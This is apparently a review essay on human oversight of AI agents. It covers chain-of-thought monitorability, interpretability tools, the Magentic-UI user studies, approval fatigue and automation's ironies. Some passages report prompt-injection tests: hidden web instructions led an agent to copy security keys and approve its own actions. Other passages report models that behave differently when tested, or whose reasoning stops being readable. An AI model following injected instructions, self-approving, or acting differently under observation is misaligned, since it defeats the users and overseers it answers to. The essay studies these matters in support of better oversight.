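A model's written reasoning is text it produces on the way to an answer, not a direct reading of its computation. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, accepts that the two may differ but says they are often meaningfully correlated in current models. One reason is that standard designs cannot carry out a long series of steps without writing some of them down, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. Monitoring the text is therefore most useful against harms that require complex reasoning. It may miss harms that require little reasoning, such as deleting the wrong email.

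Guan and colleagues argue that written reasoning does not have to be faithful to the internal computation, as long as a monitor can use it to predict the property of interest. That seems right for a monitor that only raises alarms, but an operator who wants to correct the agent also needs to know what caused the action. On Woodward's account, a stated reason is a cause of the action only if changing the reason would change the action. If an agent says it archived a message because the message was old, but the actual cause was the sender's address, a new rule about age won't fix the problem.

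Training can also weaken the connection between an agent's written reasoning and its behaviour. If developers reward reasoning for looking acceptable, the text may improve while the behaviour stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to avoid this where they can. It also refrains from recommending that they publish raw reasoning, because public scrutiny could push them to tidy it up. This is a sensible way to protect the evidence, but operators outside the company may never see the text most useful for monitoring.

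Developers can also grade a model's reasoning by accident during training. OpenAI did this with some of its models, then investigated and concluded that it probably had little effect on how well their reasoning could be monitored. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

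### How the view could degrade

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors came from several AI companies and research groups, called models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI still found this reasoning generally easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that the reasoning would become harder to monitor as models grew more capable.

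The November study used two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning text looks like. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training did better at solving problems without written reasoning, as did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could each increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The two findings are compatible because a model may be able to control its reasoning text without defeating a monitor.

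The AI Security Institute had examined the wider problem in May, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. It argues that oversight currently relies on features that AI systems happen to have, such as reasoning, storing memories and communicating with one another in text. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep adjusting the network itself between sessions. Much of what an owner can now read would then become internal activity that they could not read directly. The owner of the email agent could no longer open a memory file and see that the agent had listed the accountant as a newsletter.

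The agent's actions would still be visible, but Taylor and colleagues consider them only a minimum basis for oversight, one that works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. They also warn that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

The experts disagreed about some of this, including whether designs that reason without text will become dominant. The report's ratings of likelihood and severity are also judgements. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the institute's pre-release tests of leading models. Many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

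Developers may be able to reverse part of this decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*).

Here *R* is the reasoning, *Y* is the output and *H* is entropy, the measure of unpredictability that Conant and Ashby used. The quantity is large when the output is hard to predict without the reasoning but easy to predict with it. The extra training improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had first made less monitorable. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not first been made less monitorable. But a monitor can use reasoning to predict an output that the reasoning didn't produce, so this training might help operators less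 when they want to know what caused an output.

### Turning internal activity into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have to look inside them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and toward work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

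One of the team's tools translates internal activity into sentences. As a model reads, its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent intermediate results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation *h* into a written description *t*. The other sees only the description and learns to produce an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation:

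*h* → *t* → *ĥ*.

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. A description that leaves out something important usually leads to a worse estimate, so training favours descriptions that contain more of the information.

Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its output did not mention this. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. A similar tool might have helped Yue if it had shown that her agent was treating deletion as approved.

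However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the second copy might learn to extract information from a phrase that means something else to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested. The difference between *h* and *ĥ* is also a partial check, much as an observer's prediction error is for a power plant. A large difference is a sign that the description has missed something, but a small difference does not prove that every sentence in the description is true.

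Anthropic's team has also developed the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work in *Circuits Updates* on an improved version, in which the readout at each layer is a single linear map, like the matrix *C* that connects a plant's state to its display.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

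### Shorthand between agents

Agents that work together can understand one another's messages better than a person reading them would. Suppose one email agent sorts messages and another moves them. On Monday the first writes, "Archive newsletters older than a year, but keep anything from the accountant." On Tuesday it writes, "Same rule, new batch," and by Friday, "R1, batch 6." The second agent can follow each message because it has the earlier ones in its context. An owner who opens the log on Friday cannot tell from "R1, batch 6" that the rule protects the accountant's mail.

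This can happen without either agent hiding anything. Short messages save time and space, and human colleagues abbreviate too. But agents can also lose track of what an abbreviation means. If compaction removes Monday's message from the second agent's working text, both agents may keep using "R1" while only one still has the exception for the accountant. In the log, the label still looks as if it has one fixed meaning.

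Training could make agents' shorthand harder for people to read. If developers train agents together and reward only the joint result, the agents get no extra reward for writing readable messages, as long as the receiving agent responds correctly. A penalty for long messages would further encourage shorthand. Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor.

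One of the failures that concern Reid and colleagues in systems of several agents is communication that drifts until people can't understand it. Designers can make this less likely by requiring agents to state the action and its targets in full in each message, or by having the harness expand every abbreviation from a fixed list. They can also show a single message to a model that has seen none of the earlier ones and ask what the receiver is supposed to do. If the model can't answer, a person reading the log probably can't either.

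These measures are easiest when one organisation runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues explain that when several organisations share a system, none of them controls all of it. A company can require its own purchasing agent to write in full sentences, but it needs its suppliers' agreement before it can expect the same from their agents.

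## Interfaces for checking an agent's work

Even when agents write in full sentences, their operator may have far too much to read. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes five agents that exchanged 71 messages, totalling more than 6,000 words, to answer one question about baseball statistics. The answer was wrong, and the length of the log did not help anyone find the mistake. Designers have built several interfaces to make such checking easier, and researchers have begun to test whether people find more errors with them.

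### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and work with files. One agent, the orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns each step to another agent or to the user.

Suppose someone asks the agents for a charger for their Surface laptop, and the plan begins with a search on Amazon. The agents don't start until the user accepts the plan, so a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can change that step first. While the agents work, half of the screen lists their steps and the other half shows the browser they are using. The user can click in that browser to take control, fix something and hand control back. When a step is finished, its actions fold away under its title, and the user can unfold them later to see screenshots taken during the step.

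Magentic-UI needs the user's approval before it takes some actions. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks for approval, but it scrolls without asking because scrolling is never irreversible. The effect of a click depends on the button, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval.

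Each feature mainly serves one of the four properties:

| Feature | Property | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Defined transitions: the user sees what should happen next | An agent may do more in a step than the description mentions |
| List of steps and actions | Stable primitives: the user has named units to inspect and discuss | The steps are prose, and some combine several ideas |
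| Live browser and screenshots | Observable state: the user sees the web page as well as the agent's account of it | They show only the part of the page that was on the screen |
| Taking over the browser | Causal feedback: the user acts and sees the result at once | The user can't change the agent's code this way |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Defined transitions: these actions cannot follow without consent | A language model decides which clicks count |

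Taking over the browser also gives the user an effective response, which none of the four properties guarantees. Mozannar and colleagues could have made the plan a Python program, which would have allowed branches and loops, but fewer people could have read it.

The researchers also tested Magentic-UI's safeguards with 24 attacks, such as web pages containing hidden instructions for the agent. None worked against the standard version. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to copy private security keys. In one case, they led it to log in to Magentic-UI's own web page and approve its own actions, so an approval rule protects the user only if the agent can't reach the approve button.

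In another test, a language model simulated a user with some knowledge of how to solve each task. The agents completed 51.9% of the tasks with this help and 30.3% alone, although they asked for help in only 10% of tasks. In some other tasks, they produced no answer and the simulated user supplied one. This is evidence that a little advice can help agents a lot. It is weak evidence about oversight, because the simulated user mostly had to respond when the agents turned to it, whereas a real user also has to notice errors that the agents have missed.

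### What people missed

Real users were less successful at that. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 participants. All of them worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so most people would probably do worse.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, these are the results:

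| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Find all the tuna appetisers on a cooking site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to some of the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price it could not find |

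The pizza error resembles the agent Ash's report of a deletion that had not happened. The participant had added two side dishes to the order and read in the log that all three items were in the cart. The participant believed the log, even though the cart itself was in the browser on the same screen.

The agent's errors in the aquarium task were less obvious. In six attempts, the agent estimated the missing price. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

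Participants also let through errors they had seen. One accepted five recipes out of six as "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". The first decision seems sensible for somebody planning a dinner, but it means researchers can't always score a result as right or wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored generously, counting the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else.

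Mozannar and colleagues appear to describe the same sessions, since the tasks and several of the remarks match. Participants gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and three-quarters agreed that it was easy to use. People can evidently find a display easy to use and still miss what matters in it, so a good usability score is weak evidence that the display helps them oversee an agent.

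### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants had complained that the steps, screenshots and explanations were long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with screenshots behind the boxes.
- A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered Fridays. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

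Participants saw finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as right for some tasks. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
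| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification and worst with the flowchart, but each summary had its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also spent longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart. Some disliked the specification because it gave no narrative of what the agent had done, but this may have been part of its advantage if it led participants to look for themselves.

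### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. People often judge a colleague's work by its process too, and this catches some mistakes, such as a missing step or a poorly chosen source.

A summary of an agent's process mostly shows which steps the agent took, but many errors happen inside a step. A box labelled "Find the child's ticket price" looks the same whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or estimated it.

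A reasonable process is also weak evidence when nearly every run has one. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and its process looks reasonable in 90% of the runs that end right and 80% of those that end wrong. Someone who sees a reasonable process should then raise their estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only about 53%. Language models are very good at producing plausible plans, so the real figures may well be close together. (The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, but the problem would remain if they matched exactly.)

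The specification helps because it directs users to check the result. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries gave unwarranted confidence in the work. Stating an assumption such as "the family lives outside Washington" also helps, because it shows the user a choice that a list of completed actions would leave out. But a specification can mislead in the same way as a flowchart. In the third study, one participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them.

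### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For that study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Participants could click a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

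The paper gives each difference as an effect size called Hedges' *g*, which makes it possible to compare measures with different units, such as seconds and ratings. For two separate groups of results, it is

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>) / *s*,

where the *M* terms are the averages with the new and old displays, *s* is the standard deviation (how widely individual results typically spread around their average) and *J* is a correction for small samples. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and *J* was 0.968, so

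*g* = 0.968 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65.

The new display therefore saved about two-thirds of a standard deviation. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The main results were:

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
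| Time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Right verdicts on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more right verdicts out of 48, 37 instead of 35. The paper's breakdown implies that both came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, and that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. In this sample, then, the new design did not help people catch more errors. They caught errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one.

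One likely reason is the green tick beside each requirement marked as complete. The researchers placed the ticks according to the agent's own trace, so participants saw a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded that a requirement was met. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same defect. A finished product might do better if a separate program checked each requirement against the web page, although that program would make mistakes too.

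With only 12 participants, the size of the effects remains uncertain. The confidence intervals give the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The new display might greatly reduce the time needed to find errors, or slightly increase it. The interval for the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. The real uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest, because the calculations for time to reject a wrong answer and for misplaced confidence treat verdicts from the same person as independent.

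Small studies are much better at discovering that a problem exists. If one user in five would fall into a particular trap, the chance that at least one of 12 participants will do so is

1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup> ≈ 93%.

The three studies are therefore good evidence that experienced people miss consequential errors in these traces, partly because the process looks plausible. They can't establish how often this happens or which display is best.

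Participants in the third study could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Their behavior is also a poor guide to everyday use, because several said they would not put in that much effort for a low-stakes task, and an agent saves little work if its user has to repeat everything.

### Rewinding a run

A person who has found a suspicious step may want to know whether it caused the wrong answer. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers go back to an earlier point in a run, edit a message between two agents and resume the run from there. It saves each agent's state before every message, and a diagram shows where each new version of the run branches off.

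Developers get unusually direct causal feedback when they change one message and see what follows. In one baseball task, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to find the Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 and report his number of at bats. The agents often returned a famous player's figures instead. A developer could replace that instruction with one to sort the table by walks and read the top row.

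Six people first used the tool to identify errors in two failed runs. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, and they described the errors equally well with a version that had no rewinding. Eight others then had half an hour to lead the agents to the right answer, and only two succeeded. Everyone in this group edited at least one message, and more than half of their 24 edits made an instruction more specific. They rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5.

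There were several obstacles:

- Some participants asked the web-browsing agent to visit three sites in one instruction, which was reasonable but more than it could do. They didn't know what its units of work were.
- An edit late in a run often had no visible effect, perhaps because the model was still responding to the many earlier messages. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning.
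- The agents could behave differently on a second attempt even without an edit, so participants were often unsure whether their change had made the difference.

Repeating the run after an edit would help distinguish a real improvement from luck. If an agent gets the right answer one time in five by luck, a single success after an edit proves little. Three successes in a row would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. Repeating runs takes patience and computing time, but experimenters deal with the same problem this way.

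AGDebugger can rewind the browser to an earlier page and scroll position, but it can't unsend an email. Epperson and colleagues conclude that developers need stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, which Magentic-UI's approvals are meant to provide.

### Checking while the work is under way

All the participants in the second and third Magentic-UI studies judged finished work. Users can instead check each result before the agent builds on it, as in Van Clief and McDermott's numbered folders.

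*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for researchers in which the user and an agent share a plan. The user can assign each step to themselves or to the agent. If the agent searches for papers, for example, the user can remove irrelevant ones and add others before the agent summarises them. The user can also change the rest of the plan after seeing a result, or let the agent run all the steps without stopping.

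Sixteen researchers each did one task from their own work with Cocoa and another with an ordinary chat window that used the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session passively inspecting results, compared with 54% with the chat, and they spent more time editing. They removed about two of the roughly 13 items each step produced.

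Removing a bad paper from a list catches an error early, so this result is promising. But Feng and colleagues did not plant errors or count the errors participants missed. Participants may have spent less time inspecting because checking was easier or because they did less of it. In a later trial, seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, particularly those involving deep reading or deciding what was new about an idea. They seem to have learned where they did not want to depend on the agent, which would have been hard to learn in a single session.

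*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 248 participants. An agent handled everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights, setting an alarm and paying off a credit card. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither. The researchers counted trust in a plan as well calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating or distrusted one with a flaw. They judged trust in the finished task the same way.

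Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes as the agent worked, which could improve the results. It did not make their trust better calibrated. He et al. think plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong, which fits what participants said in the Magentic-UI studies. Involvement also took considerable mental effort, and some edits made the plan worse.

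In this experiment, people who took part became less confident in their decisions, whereas the new Magentic-UI display made people more confident. Both results could be right, since editing a plan may show people how much can go wrong, while they may take a row of ticks to mean that someone has already checked. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current model would need less correction, but it would also write more convincing plans, and there is no reason to think that users would find its remaining errors easier to spot.

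### What guidance asks for

Legibility increasingly appears in official guidance on agents. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities in AI safety from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. A companion report on agents lists legibility as one of ten principles for managing their risks, alongside auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. According to the report, the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably in maturity.

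The Magentic-UI studies suggest that the evidence for legibility is still thin. Magentic-UI would probably satisfy most checklists, since it has a visible plan, a record of every action, screenshots, a pause button and approvals, but people using it still accepted a ticket price the agent had guessed.

Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but an agent that orders pizza would not qualify. Article 14 also calls for designs that help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. The green ticks appear to have increased that danger.

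As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations that must comply should check which date is now in force.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. A company could partly test whether its oversight is effective by giving its reviewers finished runs that contain known errors and counting how many they catch. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants caught just over half of the errors, even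 though they were experienced, knew that their job was to judge the answers, and could use the whole web to check them.

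## The operator's attention and skill

The participants in those studies checked answers because researchers had asked them to. Most operators have other work to do, and they may supervise the same system for years. Kalman's test establishes what information is available, but a display can contain everything operators need and still not help them if they don't look at it or if they find the important part too late.

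According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, central monitors in hospitals commonly show dozens of readings from several patients at once, which fragments the staff's attention. An emergency with one patient can occupy everyone nearby, so that nobody watches the other patients' readings even though the monitors still display them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

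Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation can make this worse in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, and the operator must also watch for faults and take over when one occurs. The operator therefore has to handle rare, hard cases without the routine work that would have been practice for them.

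An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the plant may control it like a beginner when they have to take over. Since they take over only when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual. They may also be unable to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

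Knowledge also fades, because people most easily remember what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it. In Bainbridge's time, former manual operators were monitoring the new automated plants, and there was some concern that the next generation would never acquire their skills. An operator also has to know the plant's present state. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do this.

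Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

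If a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. People have similarly accepted an agent's wrong answer because its process looked reasonable.

Bainbridge drew on earlier research, mostly on process plants and cockpits, and not all of it applies to an agent that sorts email, since that task requires no delicate manual control. But someone who has let an agent sort their mail for a year may no longer know which senders matter, so they may not notice that they have stopped hearing from their accountant.

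Supervising a system can also improve the supervisor's own skills. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor. In interviews, three of them said that reading the AI's teaching had helped them develop professionally. Three interviews are weak evidence, but the finding is compatible with Bainbridge's account, because these tutors were still thinking about how to teach, whereas an operator waiting for a rare fault gets little practice.

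### Showing operators more

If operators lose track of what automation is doing, designers could show them more of its workings. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, selected from 1,714 search results, that compared different degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military. One interface, for example, showed an autonomous squad member's resources and priorities, how its resources would change, and how uncertain all this was.

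Transparency tended to help people who were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising agents. They generally understood the situation better and performed better, without a higher mental workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored, although Bainbridge worried most about that task. The results also varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. An earlier review of five experiments had found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

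All 17 experiments date from before 2021, and none involved an agent whose trace runs to thousands of words. They are good evidence for adding a few well-chosen readings to a display, but weak evidence for showing people everything.

In an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Those who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in, and an AI agent's trace contains far more.

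### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests can lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, were accepting 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

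A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 97% of an agent's commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. The same article reports an experiment that provides much stronger evidence of carelessness. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

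Testers paid less attention as they handled more requests, but about five in six missed the command even near the beginning, so fatigue can explain only part of the result. They were working in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, 13.6% is so low that only a very large correction would make it reassuring.

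Even an attentive operator cannot properly judge some requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script.

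People seem to pay more attention to decisions that are larger and less frequent. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They may have rejected many of those plans over taste rather than danger, but they were evidently reading them.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

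This may well be a better use of their attention, but the figures do not show that they catch more errors. Users have more occasions to interrupt an agent that no longer stops to ask. Only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. A tool that used past approvals to decide what to allow could treat a tired person's clicks as considered preferences.

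### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get their own work done while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces more than they can read, so they rely on quick signs of quality, such as a sensible plan or code that passes its tests. The longer they leave the work to the agent, the less able they are to judge it.

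Training could then reinforce the problem, even if nobody intends it to. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they will reward models for whatever tired people approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

The testers' results support this argument's claim about attention, but the evidence for lost skill is less direct. It comes largely from other kinds of automation, people's accounts of their own work, and early studies, such as one that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training only as a possibility.

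They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule it out. The experienced users who interrupt more often may already be adapting.

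### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, which is too short to show how the work changes over several weeks. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

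The tutors found the workload manageable and felt free to do the task in their own way. But they also found it repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could not see whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. In causal feedback terms, the effects of their actions were neither visible nor timely.

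In week 9, the researchers changed six things:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tutors could filter conversations, for example by length | They liked choosing what to review, though the work was still repetitive |
| Tutors could share a conversation with the others | It created a sense of community; they had already been doing this privately |
| Tutors received comments on their own feedback | They valued the comments but wanted them more often |
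| Tutors could save a conversation for later | They had little need for it, but one used it to bring hard cases to colleagues |
| Tutors could send a message to a student | They could intervene more directly, but students were anonymous and could not reply |
| The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | The purpose of the work became clearer, but tutors wanted to see continuing effects |

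After the changes, all but one of the tutors rated their sense of mastery higher. But they still did not know whether their feedback mattered. A better screen could not have fixed this, because most of their feedback had no effect to display.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had judged the same thing a problem in one chat and acceptable in another. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody in charge has to decide what counts as an error. Without that decision, each reviewer applies their own standard, and nobody can measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

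The study's eight participants used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study did not measure whether they became better or worse at finding mistakes. It does show that overseers can come to regard the work as a chore even when they have time, freedom and a usable display.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Companies hope to save money by having each person supervise several agents. Researchers in robotics faced this question earlier, and Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed an estimate called fan-out. Suppose an agent runs alone for *T* minutes and then needs *A* minutes of a person's attention. The number of agents that one person can keep busy is about

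*N* = (*T* + *A*) / *A*.

If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the operator's attention, one operator can handle 24/4 = 6 agents. The operator attends to each agent in turn while the other five work, and gets back to the first just as it stops again.

This estimate leaves out the time spent switching between agents. If the operator needs 2 minutes to recall what each agent was doing, every visit takes 6 minutes and the estimate falls to 26/6, or about four agents. If they need 15 minutes, like Bainbridge's plant operators before a shift, it falls to 39/19, or about two. The estimate also assumes that agents stop at convenient intervals. With six agents and no switching time, the operator is already busy for all 24 minutes of every cycle, so if two agents stop at once, one must wait.

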